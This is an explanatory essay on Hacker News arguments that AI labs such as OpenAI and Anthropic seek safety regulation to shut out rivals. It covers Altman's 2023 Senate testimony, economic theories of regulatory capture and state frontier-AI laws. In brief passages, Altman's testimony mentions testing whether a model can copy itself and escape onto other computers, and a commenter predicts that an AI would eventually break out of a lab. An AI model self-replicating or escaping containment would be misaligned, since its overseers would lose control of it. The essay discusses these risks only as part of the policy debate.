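# Hacker News and the charge that AI labs seek regulation to shut out competitors

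## What did Altman ask the Senate for, and what is regulatory capture?

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked a subcommittee of the US Senate to regulate his own industry. He wanted a federal agency that would license the most powerful AI models and could revoke those licenses. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers and startup founders, said OpenAI wanted rules that it could afford and its smaller rivals could not. They called this regulatory capture, and they have since made the same charge against other AI companies. The charge combines three questions that need separate answers: what a rule would do to competition, why a company asks for it, and whether the danger it addresses is real.

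### The request

Altman testified beside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows his proposal becoming more definite during the hearing. In his opening statement, he suggested only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability. Senator Lindsey Graham then compared AI to nuclear power, which requires a license to build a plant, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said yes, and agreed that the licensing agency should be able to put a company out of business by revoking its license.

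Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which two or three rules they would write. Altman first proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He also proposed tests for dangerous abilities that a model would have to pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. When Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer such rules, Altman replied that he loved his current job. He also said that he held no equity in OpenAI. This is relevant to his motives, though an executive can want his company to succeed without owning a share of it.

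Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that his proposals were meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, and not for the models of 2023. Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on where to draw the line for which models the rules would cover. Altman answered that the easiest line would be an amount of compute, the computing power that goes into a model. The figure would have to change over time, and could come down as developers find more efficient methods. He would rather set the line by ability, such as being able to manipulate people's behavior or beliefs, or to help create novel biological agents. Startups, individual researchers and the open-source community, which publishes models for anyone to download and modify, could continue working below the line under "a different framework".

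Senator Peter Welch came closest to the later charge when he asked what perils a new agency would bring. Altman said that the United States might slow its own industry and let China move ahead, and that the agency might impose a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Marcus then called the danger regulatory capture and described a government that only appears to act, while "we just keep out the little players".

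Altman had described the harm his critics accuse him of seeking to the same people he was asking for a law, though a cynic would expect him to do that. The claim that he asked for a license on all AI models is wrong. The weakness in his testimony is that he told Welch small developers would still have to "comply with things", because a smaller model can also do great harm, but never said which things.

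Witnesses with larger commercial interests did not consistently ask for stricter regulation. IBM, an established company, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Marcus, a critic of the labs who complained in his opening statement that OpenAI had become largely beholden to Microsoft, asked for more than Altman did on some points. He wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives to medicines, and a monitoring agency with authority to recall products. He also made the strictest demand of the morning on open source when he gave Auto-GPT, an open-source program that lets a language model act on the internet, as his example of something that should have to satisfy an outside agency before release.

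Six days later, Altman and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, put the exemption for small developers in writing. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they proposed an international authority, modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites, for AI far more capable than anything that then existed. It would inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing resources, and could restrict how the developer deploys the result. They wanted to spare companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" from such burdens, including licenses and audits, but gave no figure for the threshold. They also suggested that the leading developers, backed by a new organization, might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. Readers already suspicious of the labs could find this more worrying than the licenses, because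 antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to limit their output.

In *Questions for the Record*, his written replies to the senators in June, Altman (2023) again supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. He compared this to the licensing of air travel, drug manufacturing and banking. He listed how to avoid unduly burdening smaller firms among the "many open questions", so the exemption was a stated principle with no mechanism. On the day of the hearing, Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules. Fortune (2025) reported that when Altman next testified, in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI down.

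### Why the request met suspicion

Many analysts took the senators' friendliness toward Altman as a sign that regulatory capture was likely, according to Last Week in AI's *Decoding the Discussion*. Programmers had a more specific reason for doubt, a leaked Google memo that Patel and Ahmad (2023) had published in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* on 4 May, twelve days before the hearing. A moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a firm's customers. Love, Metz and Alba (2023), in *'We have no secret sauce'*, named the memo's writer as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer, and reported that people at Google had shared it thousands of times since he posted it in early April.

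Sernau thought that Google and OpenAI were watching each other while open-source developers overtook them both. His account starts with LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023 for approved researchers only. It leaked within about a week. Nine days after the leak, someone had it running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, and the next day Stanford released a version that could follow instructions. Much of this rapid progress came from low-rank adaptation, a technique that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of adjustments, up to several thousand times smaller than a full update. Developers could now customize a model in an evening on a good laptop.

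People remembered Sernau's timeline for its prices. Vicuna, a model from a group of universities, cost $300 to train. Koala, from Berkeley, cost $100, and in a test run by its makers, people preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model when free, unrestricted ones were about as good.

The memo is weaker evidence about OpenAI than its fame suggests. Read alongside the testimony, it seems to suggest a motive, since a company without a moat would have reason to ask Washington for a license requirement. But Sernau worked for a competitor and gave only his own opinion, and SemiAnalysis, which published the memo, added a note saying that it disagreed. The Koala result counts every tie in Koala's favor, and Sernau himself granted that ChatGPT kept a slight edge. He also proposed a commercial remedy, in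 which Google would publish some small models and work with outside developers, and did not propose asking the government for protection.

Altman described the market in nearly the opposite way. He told Senator Cory Booker that only a small number of companies could train the most capable models, "just because of the resources required", and he saw some safety benefit in that, since a government would have fewer developers to watch. On either view, a license for the very largest models was an odd way to shut out the competitors of 2023. If Altman was right, cost already kept small rivals away from the frontier, and a license would add little. Sernau saw the threat to OpenAI in small, cheap models, but Altman proposed to leave those largely alone.

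The suspicion makes more sense as a worry about later years. A threshold defined by ability stays fixed while open models improve, so they will eventually reach it, and Altman had already said that a threshold defined by compute might be lowered. An exemption for models below the threshold protects open-source developers only while their models remain below it.

### What "capture" means

Economists had been arguing about requests like Altman's for half a century. In the classic paper on the subject, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Many economists had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Stigler pointed out that firms want things only a state can give them, such as subsidies, fixed prices and, most relevant here, control over who may enter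 the market. Firms often get these things because a few firms with a lot at stake organize more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little.

In *Regulatory Capture* (2006), Ernesto Dal Bó reviewed the research that followed and found the term used in two senses. In the broad sense, capture is any process by which special interests influence what the state does. In the narrow sense, it is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them.

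Senator Josh Hawley was using the narrow sense at the hearing when he said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He preferred to let injured people sue. A captured agency goes easy on the firms it oversees. Its staff may depend on those firms for information or hope to work for them later. The United States had no AI licensing agency in 2023, so Hawley's remark, applied to Altman's proposal, could only be a prediction.

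Commenters on Hacker News more often mean what economists call raising rivals' costs. A firm can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose every developer must pay $1 million a year for audits. That is a tiny share of revenue for a company that takes in billions, but half the revenue of a startup that takes in $2 million. The large firm doesn't need to corrupt the agency to benefit. It gains most when officials are honest and strict, which is the opposite of what Hawley feared, so a critic who makes both charges at once should explain how they fit together.

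Welch had recommended the agency by reminding the witnesses that Congress set up a commission when railroads were "running rampant" over farmers. Economists have long used that body, the Interstate Commerce Commission of 1887, as a stock example of capture. In 1935 Congress extended its powers to trucking, with the railroads' support. A new trucking company then needed the commission's permission to operate between states, and established carriers could object to its application. Congress did not remove most of these barriers until 1980.

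Sometimes people with nothing to gain from a rule support it alongside a firm that would benefit. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). The title refers to laws that close liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they profit when their legal competitors have to close for the day. The Baptists' public support gives politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws.

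The hearing fits this pattern at least on the surface, since Marcus and Altman both told Graham that they wanted a licensing agency. It is harder to say whether Altman was playing the Baptist or the bootlegger, and he could have been playing both. Under Yandle's theory, the bootlegger's profit is no evidence that drink is harmless, and the law can enrich bootleggers even when the Baptist is sincere, though people on each side are tempted to assume otherwise.

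Much of this argument has taken place on Hacker News. Y Combinator, a fund that invests in very young companies, has run the site since 2007, and Altman was the fund's president from 2014 to 2019. Registered users post links, comment on them and vote. Users whose posts have earned enough votes can also flag comments or vote them down. Two moderators oversee the discussion, and software looks for groups who vote together to promote a story. A comment's votes reflect what that day's readers liked and can't be treated as an opinion poll. Many of those readers have founded startups or work for them, so they, like Altman's company, have a financial stake in who pays for AI regulation.

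## How have Hacker News commenters argued for and against the charge?

Hacker News users were making the charge on the day Altman testified and were still making it in the summer of 2026, by then mostly against Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. In 2023 they spoke up for startups and open-source developers. By 2026 they worried most about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and many of which now come from China.

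The threads are good evidence of which arguments people make, but not of how many developers accept them, because users choose whether to comment and one persistent user can make much of the case. A tally of hostile comments from 2026 would count one user three times, because that user called OpenAI's policy plan a blueprint for regulatory capture in one thread, made the same charge against Anthropic at length in another, and warned in a third, about an Illinois audit bill, that AI regulation would become a censorship machine.

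### A letter to the Senate

On the day of the hearing, an engineer posted a template for a letter to a senator. The engineer wrote that Altman wanted to put up roadblocks that would only give OpenAI a monopoly, and that the engineer's employer, which sold products with AI in them, could not have invested in the technology if such roadblocks had existed two years earlier. The engineer accepted some regulation, arguing that research should be free but that the government should review AI products once they were ready for widespread use. The engineer also wanted Congress to worry about jobs, the electric grid and health care, and not about an AI hacking its way out of a laboratory, which the engineer said nobody could explain how it would do. Another user wrote a ruder version, accusing Altman of rent-seeking (using political favor to make money) and promising to watch the senator's campaign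 finances for bribes.

One reader asked whether the engineer was arguing against what he imagined Altman would say. The question was fair, because Altman's threshold would probably have exempted a manufacturer adding AI to its products in 2021.

But another commenter thought that exempting small companies was how capture would work. As they neared the threshold, small companies would have to raise a great deal of money for compliance or sell themselves to a company that already had the lawyers. Most would sell, and the small firms would become a "feeder" system for the large ones. This is a better argument than the letter's because it takes Altman's exemption at face value. But it assumes that compliance would cost a lot compared with what a company near the threshold already spends on computing, and the commenter gave no figures.

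The engineer's point about escaping AI drew the sharpest reply. A former system administrator, who used to break into his own machines for fun, could not believe that anyone would in effect dismiss a risk because nobody knows how it would happen. He wrote that security is extremely hard, and he thought an AI would almost certainly break out eventually. His experience supports his objection to dismissing such risks, since people who defend computers are often surprised by how attackers get in, but it doesn't show whether licensing would help.

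Others disputed when regulation should begin. One commenter objected that a product can do harm well before widespread use, and described a company that gives a few testers a program for making realistic video. One tester uses it to make fake pornography of a real person. The small release makes the harm worse, because hardly anyone knows that such a program exists and so nobody believes the victim's denials. The commenter would regulate from the first release outside the company, as a restaurant has to meet health rules on its opening night.

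One commenter replied by using the same example to argue against regulation. If the danger is that people don't know what AI can do, the commenter argued, wide adoption would teach them, while regulation would only drive development underground, where the public learns nothing. A response compared AI with medicines. It argued that millions of people can take a drug without learning whether the pills match the label, and that when a team of PhDs needs weeks to work out why a model did something, ordinary users won't find out by using the product.

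Several commenters wanted the law to punish harmful uses and leave the technology alone. One wrote that gasoline can burn down a neighbor's house, and governments ban arson rather than gasoline. Someone else replied that a person's freedom to run a program at home differs from a company's freedom to sell a service without safeguards. Altman's proposal concerned companies, though a license for models above a threshold would also apply to someone who wanted to give such a model away.

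A few commenters looked for a middle position. One suggested registration instead of licensing, with a single public page that names a contact person and describes the model, its training data and perhaps its intended use. A startup could fill that in quickly, so it probably wouldn't keep anyone out, and it would give the government something to build later rules on. Another commenter granted that Altman might have an ulterior motive but still thought someone should be managing AI safety. The same person then suggested that OpenAI might have foreseen the backlash and be counting on it to kill oversight altogether. There was no evidence for this, but it shows how hard it is to infer motive from the request for regulation alone, since a suspicious reader could see it as a plan either to get regulation or to prevent it.

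### Whether money already kept rivals out

The most useful challenge to the charge in 2023 came from a commenter who asked which of OpenAI's proposals would be a serious barrier to starting an AI company. The commenter argued that if OpenAI feared a rival like itself, the need for computing power was already the obstacle, and any company that could pay for the computing could also pay for the paperwork.

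Some answered that the cost of computing would not remain an obstacle. One expected open-source developers to catch up within a year or two. Another pointed to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that cost about $600,000 to train, could run on an iPhone and, in this commenter's view, had pretty much killed OpenAI's DALL-E. A third expected language models to become ten times more efficient in the foreseeable future. If they were right, a license could become the main barrier as computing became affordable. But nobody in the exchange had an example of a language model that had undercut OpenAI's best in the same way.

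Commenters also disagreed about whom OpenAI had to fear. One named Facebook, Amazon and Google, which had the money and the computers and had lacked only the organization to use them. Ordinary safety rules would not stop companies of that size, so the commenter concluded that OpenAI must want the government to approve particular firms by name, though Altman had not asked for that. Another thought the worry about open source was misplaced, because Linux can in theory do what Windows does and Microsoft is still rich. Companies keep customers through products, contracts and habit, so OpenAI could keep its customers even if a free model matched its own.

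The simplest suggestion was that the government might require a license to buy or rent enough powerful chips to train a model. That would stop a rival before it had trained anything, even if prices fell. It would also go further than Altman's request.

### Guesses about OpenAI's motives

That month, in *Why is OpenAI pushing for regulation so much?*, foadm called the dangers of AI ridiculously overstated and asked the forum what OpenAI's motive was. The five answers on record mostly agreed with foadm. Peritract thought that talk of "robot gods" excited customers, hindered competitors, pointed regulators at the wrong problems and let OpenAI dismiss other criticism. Another commenter, cratermoon, thought the rules would write OpenAI's business model into law. Only ftxbro suggested a motive other than capture, which was that OpenAI might expect regulation to come anyway and want some goodwill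 from the regulators before it did.

The commenter rvz gave the fullest version of the theory, arguing that OpenAI could not win a price war against free models and so was frightening governments into allowing only licensed and "compliant" ones. News that OpenAI was preparing its own open-source model seems to count against this, but rvz saw it as part of the scheme, because OpenAI's free model would be one of the compliant ones. The theory is hard to test when contrary evidence can be fitted into it this easily. Bostonian more cautiously quoted Adam Smith's remark that people in the same trade seldom meet without conspiring against the public, and added that he could not prove this was such a case.

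Commenters accused OpenAI of regulatory capture even when it asked for less regulation. In March 2025 the company proposed that AI developers who volunteered their models for federal review should get protection from state rules on the security of frontier models, the most capable ones. One commenter said he would not be surprised if OpenAI had lobbied for the state rules it now wanted relief from, though he had no evidence. Another thought this was worse than ordinary capture, where the company that pushes for a rule at least obeys it.

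This led commenters to argue about what the word means. One used it to mean raising rivals' costs, as when a carmaker that owns a wind tunnel wants the law to require one. Others had only heard it used in Hawley's sense, for regulators who work for the industry. A commenter who had seen large government purchases up close described a quieter method, in which the biggest vendors reach officials early and "helpfully" educate them, until the official request uses one vendor's product name as the general term. The charge against OpenAI's 2025 proposal makes some sense under this last definition, since voluntary review would bring the company into regular contact with its reviewers. The charge needs further argument if the word means raising rivals' costs, because relief from state rules would help any developer that agreed to the review.

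One commenter predicted that OpenAI, which now had its training data, would probably push for stronger copyright law or limits on collecting text from the web to make it harder for newcomers to compete. In the same set of proposals, OpenAI asked for roughly the opposite, a right to train on copyrighted work.

By the end of 2025, some users were answering the safety argument by pointing to a different danger. kouteiheika wrote that the "real risk" was that the rich and powerful would keep AI behind closed doors and leave everyone else with a censored version. This argument does not depend on the labs' motives, since even a sincere lab could bring about that outcome.

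### Amodei's essay

In June 2026 OpenAI published a policy blueprint that included mandatory evaluations for frontier models. The Hacker News thread on it had four comments, one of them hidden after users flagged it. None of the three visible comments defended OpenAI. The main complaint was that the plan left out open source and privacy.

A much longer thread followed that month, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "Policy on the AI Exponential". The company's accompanying announcement, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous deployments. One commenter quoted Amodei's call for mandatory outside testing of models above a threshold of computing power and paraphrased it as a plan to make testing so expensive that no open-source model could pass, "so we can pull the ladder up behind us". On this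 reading, Anthropic's warnings about its own models were preparation for the lobbying. Others pointed out that the company was about to sell shares to the public. Another commenter read the essay's demand that developers protect their model weights, the trained parameters, as a ban on open-weight models. The essay's wording doesn't go that far, since a duty to guard weights against theft need not stop a company from publishing its own. But The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'*, a commentary on the essay and the thread, found that Amodei never addressed the effect on open-weight developers, which left room for the suspicion.

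Then somebody asked for the mechanism. To reach the threshold at all, a new lab would need a ton of money, so how could testing be what kept it out? This was the 2023 objection again, and one user gave it three answers:

- The cost of reaching the threshold may not stay high forever.
- The rules could stop a competitor from releasing its weights in order to disrupt the market.
- Amodei would want a hand in designing the tests, and could shape them so that Anthropic's models passed more easily.

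The answer about releasing weights is the strongest because it applies even to wealthy competitors. A wealthy company can afford any number of tests and still lose the option of giving its model away, which is one of the few ways to hurt a rival that charges for one. The answer about falling costs depends on where the government sets the threshold and whether that threshold changes. The remark about test design was a prediction about Amodei's behavior, made without evidence, though economists who study regulatory capture would look for that kind of influence.

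A few commenters thought the suspicion was unhealthy. One wrote that companies affected by regulation are supposed to make proposals, and that the process should be able to withstand self-interested ones. Someone replied that this ignored how obviously the proposal would benefit Anthropic. Another commenter noticed that Amodei was asking for a power the government could use against Anthropic, and said he now had less sympathy for the company in its dispute with the government, which had labeled it a supply-chain risk.

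The user who had criticized OpenAI's blueprint proposed testing Amodei's good faith by asking him to promise in writing that Anthropic would never support legal restrictions on open-source, open-weight or Chinese models. But an executive who honestly believed some open models were dangerous would also have to refuse, so a refusal would not show whether Amodei was sincere.

The longest defense came from a commenter who was "completely baffled" by the others. He accepted that the head of a company about to go public had reasons to exaggerate, but he thought it far too binary to disregard everything Amodei wrote for that reason. Models, he argued, had gone in a few years from barely forming sentences to something resembling a junior developer. People had once laughed at image generators for drawing bad hands, and six months later the hands were fine. Another user wrote sarcastically that Oppenheimer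 must have feared the spread of nuclear weapons because he wanted all the profits for himself. The comparison fairly suggests that people who build a dangerous thing may be the first to understand it. But Oppenheimer was not selling bombs to the public, and the dispute about Amodei is over how far to trust a warning from someone with something to sell.

Some skeptics doubted that AI would keep advancing so quickly. One observed that aviation went from the Wright brothers to the moon within a lifetime, then slowed down when people were expecting jet packs. Another commenter agreed that AI would level off too, but said nobody knew whether it would do so at a safe level.

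The other reply was to accept the danger and ask why Anthropic was adding to it. One commenter wrote, "I act on this by not developing world-leading AI models", and asked whether Amodei might do the same, or at least support limits and taxes on building data centers. The defense was that other companies would build the models if Anthropic didn't, and that Amodei's failure to back measures against his own interest did not make his arguments wrong. This answers the demand to stop but is less convincing about data centers, because a limit on building them would slow Anthropic's rivals too. A critic can fairly say that Amodei's warnings may be true but that the remedies he chose still suit his company suspiciously well.

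The thread also shows why its balance of opinion is hard to judge. One user was suspicious of the baffled commenter, whose account was five years old but who was posting for only the second time. He explained that he often started replies but rarely posted them, partly because he felt he disagreed with the Hacker News consensus. If others do the same, the comments are more hostile to the labs than the forum's readers are. Critics of the labs also faced pressure. Users flagged the comment accusing Anthropic of using the state against competitors, and a moderator had to restore it.

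### When the rules fell on the labs

In a later thread, from 2026, commenters applied the theory to a harder case, the US government's restrictions on access to new frontier models. They understood these to mean that a lab needed approval for each customer. Some called it regulatory capture in action. One asked how it could benefit the companies, which would lose customers, look unreliable to those who remained and have less money to stay ahead. A defender of the theory replied that the customers had nowhere else to go, and someone answered that open models were only months behind. Another commenter wanted to reserve the term for cases where an industry corrupts its regulator, and thought this was "just vanilla regulation". The charge of capture also tends to leave out the government's own reasons for a rule, and a simpler explanation in the thread was that Washington was using American models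 as leverage over other countries.

Commenters who accused the large labs of pulling up the ladder feared a law too strict for everyone else, but one commenter feared that the Illinois bill would be too weak to constrain the large labs. The bill would require independent auditors to check that a lab followed its own safety standards, which the commenter compared to asking auditors to confirm that the fox was guarding the chickens according to the fox's rules.

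Commenters sometimes checked the evidence. In a discussion of proposals in Congress against Chinese AI, one user admitted finding no lobbying data but noted that Americans would have to pay for more expensive domestic models. He also thought a congressman's statement sounded like Anthropic's marketing. Another user compared the two and found that the congressman was talking about hidden vulnerabilities in Chinese models that put American data at risk, while Anthropic's posts were mainly about authoritarian governments using American models or overtaking the United States. The resemblance was weak, and companies likely to benefit from a law did not necessarily write it.

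In July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies wanted greater scrutiny of open-weight models, and that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those warning of regulatory capture. Amodei argued that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw access or update the safeguards. Commenters in a Hacker News thread that month were scathing about the two labs. One wrote that Anthropic had gone running to the government after facing a little competition. Another argued that the labs' Chinese rivals gave models away only because they had arrived late and had no better way to compete, and that nobody should mistake them for friends.

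Someone in that thread asked what Altman and Amodei would be doing differently if they really believed that AI could destroy humanity or transform it. One commenter answered that OpenAI had originally intended to share its technology so that a few corporations could not monopolize it, and had since reversed itself. OpenAI could have done so for commercial reasons, or because it came to think its models were too dangerous to share. Another commenter said that the labs had wanted regulation before they had a lead to protect, but he made an exception for OpenAI, whose support for a different Illinois bill looked to him like an attempt at regulatory capture.

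## Could safety rules shut out small rivals and open models?

A rule can hurt small companies or spare them, whatever its supporters intended. The most obvious harm is the cost of compliance, which burdens the smallest firms most.

If complying with a law cost every AI developer $5 million a year, the expense would be 50% of revenue for a firm that takes in $10 million, 1% for a firm that takes in $500 million and 0.05% for a firm that takes in $10 billion. The smallest firm would probably have to close or sell itself, while the largest could easily absorb the expense and might gain a few customers.

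If the law exempted every firm with revenue below $500 million, the $10 million firm would pay nothing, while its bigger rivals' costs would rise. The $500 million firm would still give up a share of revenue 20 times larger than the $10 billion firm would. The exemption would therefore shift the disadvantage from startups to medium-sized challengers, but it would also make it much milder. Some Hacker News commenters expected small firms to sell themselves as they neared a threshold. In this example, a firm that grew from $499 million to $501 million would face a new bill of 1% of its revenue, which is hardly a reason to sell. But the compliance cost here is made up, and if it were $100 million a year, the same firm would lose a fifth of its revenue.

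### Which developers the thresholds cover

A threshold of computing power, which counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model, covers a different set of companies than a revenue threshold. A startup with $10 million in revenue and $1 billion from investors could train an enormous model, so a computing threshold might cover it while a revenue threshold would not. A revenue threshold might cover a software company that takes in $10 billion but only builds products on other companies' models, while a computing threshold would not.

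The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, had no revenue test and could have covered that startup. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train. A state agency could have changed the number of operations from 2027, but only a new law could have changed the $100 million, as a California State Assembly committee analysis pointed out. As computing got cheaper, that dollar threshold would have exempted larger models. If prices fell by nine-tenths, a $150 million training run would cost $15 million and no longer be covered. The threshold was therefore a fairly good safeguard against what commenters feared, that regulation would become the main barrier once small developers could afford the computing.

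California's next attempt became law in 2025. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, drops the one for training cost and reserves the main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. That figure includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a small lab owned by a very large company counts as a large developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same computing and revenue thresholds, as does Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely follows the other two but adds a mandatory independent audit.

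Anthropic (2026) drew its line elsewhere in the *Advanced AI Framework*, the legislative proposal it published with Amodei's essay that June.

| Text | Developers covered | Main duties | Power to block release | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety protocol, ability to shut models down, yearly outside audit | Yes, through a court, if the risk is unreasonable | Legal, but the developer must consider what others could do with modified copies |
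| SB 53 (California, signed 2025) | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | None | Legal, with the same reports as for any other release |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus registration and a fee | Only over registration and the fee | Same as SB 53 |
| SB 315 (Illinois, from 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Similar to New York, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Only over registration and the fee | Same as SB 53 |
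| Anthropic's proposal (June 2026) | Over 10²⁵ operations, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Outside evaluation, public risk reports, security for weights | Yes, by an agency or through a court | Not mentioned |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research group CSIS, reports that as of May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Both counts are probably low, because labs often keep the number of operations secret. Anthropic's threshold would cover several times as many models as the state laws do, though only if their developers also met one of its financial tests. The spending test matters for challengers because a startup with lots of investors and few customers has very few obligations under the state laws, but would come under Anthropic's rules once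 it spent more than $1 billion a year on research.

### How close the rules come to a license

None of these texts requires a developer to get official approval before releasing each new model, as a drug company must for a new drug. SB 1047 came closest to controlling model releases. It would have prohibited developers from making a model available if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer would have judged the risk first, and the attorney general could then have sued to stop the release. Fines for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for repeat violations.

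New York's law is closer to registration than to licensing. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers details such as names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and nobody has to judge the model safe. The law also exempts universities doing academic research. A commenter had proposed a similar registration system in 2023 as a lighter alternative to licensing. The version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed has a similar filing requirement. California caps fines at $1 million per violation and New York caps them at $3 million for repeat violations, which would not bankrupt a company large enough to owe them.

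Anthropic's proposal is much stricter than current laws. An agency could act if a developer skipped a required report, hired an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the developer's safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from deploying more covered models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use. Anthropic offered lawmakers several ways to limit this power, including making the agency sue instead of acting alone.

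### Conditions that open models cannot meet

An exemption based on size doesn't help a large developer facing a condition it can't meet however much it spends. This is the main worry of Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly licenses to release or even develop them. Many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

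Howard argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always be misused. A developer who must ensure safety therefore has to offer the model as a service, like ChatGPT, and control how customers use it. Publishing the weights gives up that control, because anyone can retrain them for another purpose. If two developers train identical models, only the one running a service can give a regulator assurances about how its model is used, so a rule that holds both to the same standard ends up banning only the open model.

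Howard argued that under such a rule, people inside a few companies would have the full model and everyone else would have a restricted version. Those companies could use the full model to build the next one faster, which would widen their lead. A newcomer would need permission from a licensing board before it could try to match them, and he thought such a board would make regulatory capture very likely. He would rather regulate risky uses, such as those in medicine, and require disclosure when somebody connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

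Howard is right that a company running a service can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer, and that it can't do this once it publishes the weights. But whether a rule amounts to a ban on open models depends on how much safety it demands, and Howard was attacking a demand for something close to a guarantee. His prediction about power is also hard to reconcile with his claim that governments can't control models anyway, because weights are easy to steal and volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train new models. If so, a license would not keep the technology in a few hands for long. His answer is that rich organizations and thieves would get the full models while the law-abiding public would not. That would be bad, but it would not give OpenAI a secure monopoly.

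The difference he describes is also Amodei's reason for wanting closer scrutiny of open models. A rule based on it would favor closed developers, even if the danger fully justified the rule.

SB 1047 is an example of this under a weaker standard than a guarantee. The developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives", which included unmodified copies, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The testing requirements covered what other people might do to a model after release, including retraining it and removing its safeguards. The developer had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled, so that requirement didn't prevent it from publishing weights. The bill's supporters told developers in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that they could open-source any covered model after safety tests and a reasonable determination about its risks.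 Developers could have done this easily enough for a model with no dangerous abilities. For a model that could help make a weapon once its safeguards were removed, a hosted service might have passed where an open release would have failed.

The three signed state laws in the table avoid the problem mainly because they don't set a level of safety that a model has to reach. They count making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so a developer that publishes weights has to publish the same reports as one that sells a service.

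### Would securing the weights ban publishing them?

Anthropic's proposal is more detailed than Amodei's essay, but it doesn't ban publishing models either. Anthropic asks for defenses against outsiders and disloyal insiders. The incidents developers must report include "unauthorized exfiltration" of weights, which doesn't cover a company publishing its own model.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Senate's text all refer to securing "unreleased" weights, which makes clear that the duty ends when a developer publishes them. But Anthropic's text omits that word and doesn't mention open release. A hostile regulator could exploit the omission, and Anthropic would lose nothing by adding the word.

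The power to block models is a more serious threat to open developers. Under Anthropic's proposal, the test is whether a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe "as deployed", taking active safeguards into account. Users can remove an open model's safeguards but not a hosted model's, so an honest evaluator could pass a hosted model and fail an identical open one. And if the agency ordered a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, the developer could not comply if it had published the weights.

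The proposal would also create channels for the leading labs to report "distillation attacks" to the government and to each other. In these attacks, somebody trains a model on a stronger model's answers without permission. Companies have a fair claim to protect their work from this, but distillation is one of the cheaper ways to catch up, so these channels would help whoever is ahead.

### Who writes the tests

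A commenter had suggested that Amodei could shape the tests so that Anthropic's models passed more easily. The state laws leave little room for that because they have no common test. Each large developer must write and follow its own safety framework, and a newcomer can write a modest one. Existing firms still have a head start because, according to the legislature's findings in SB 53, the major developers already publish such frameworks voluntarily. The law mostly requires them to continue, while a newcomer has to start from nothing. Each framework must also describe how the developer approaches "industry-consensus best practices", and the biggest labs have a lot of influence over those practices.

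SB 1047 would have given established labs' practices more weight. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared its safety protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A new lab with a sound but unusual method might have had to explain why it differed from OpenAI's.

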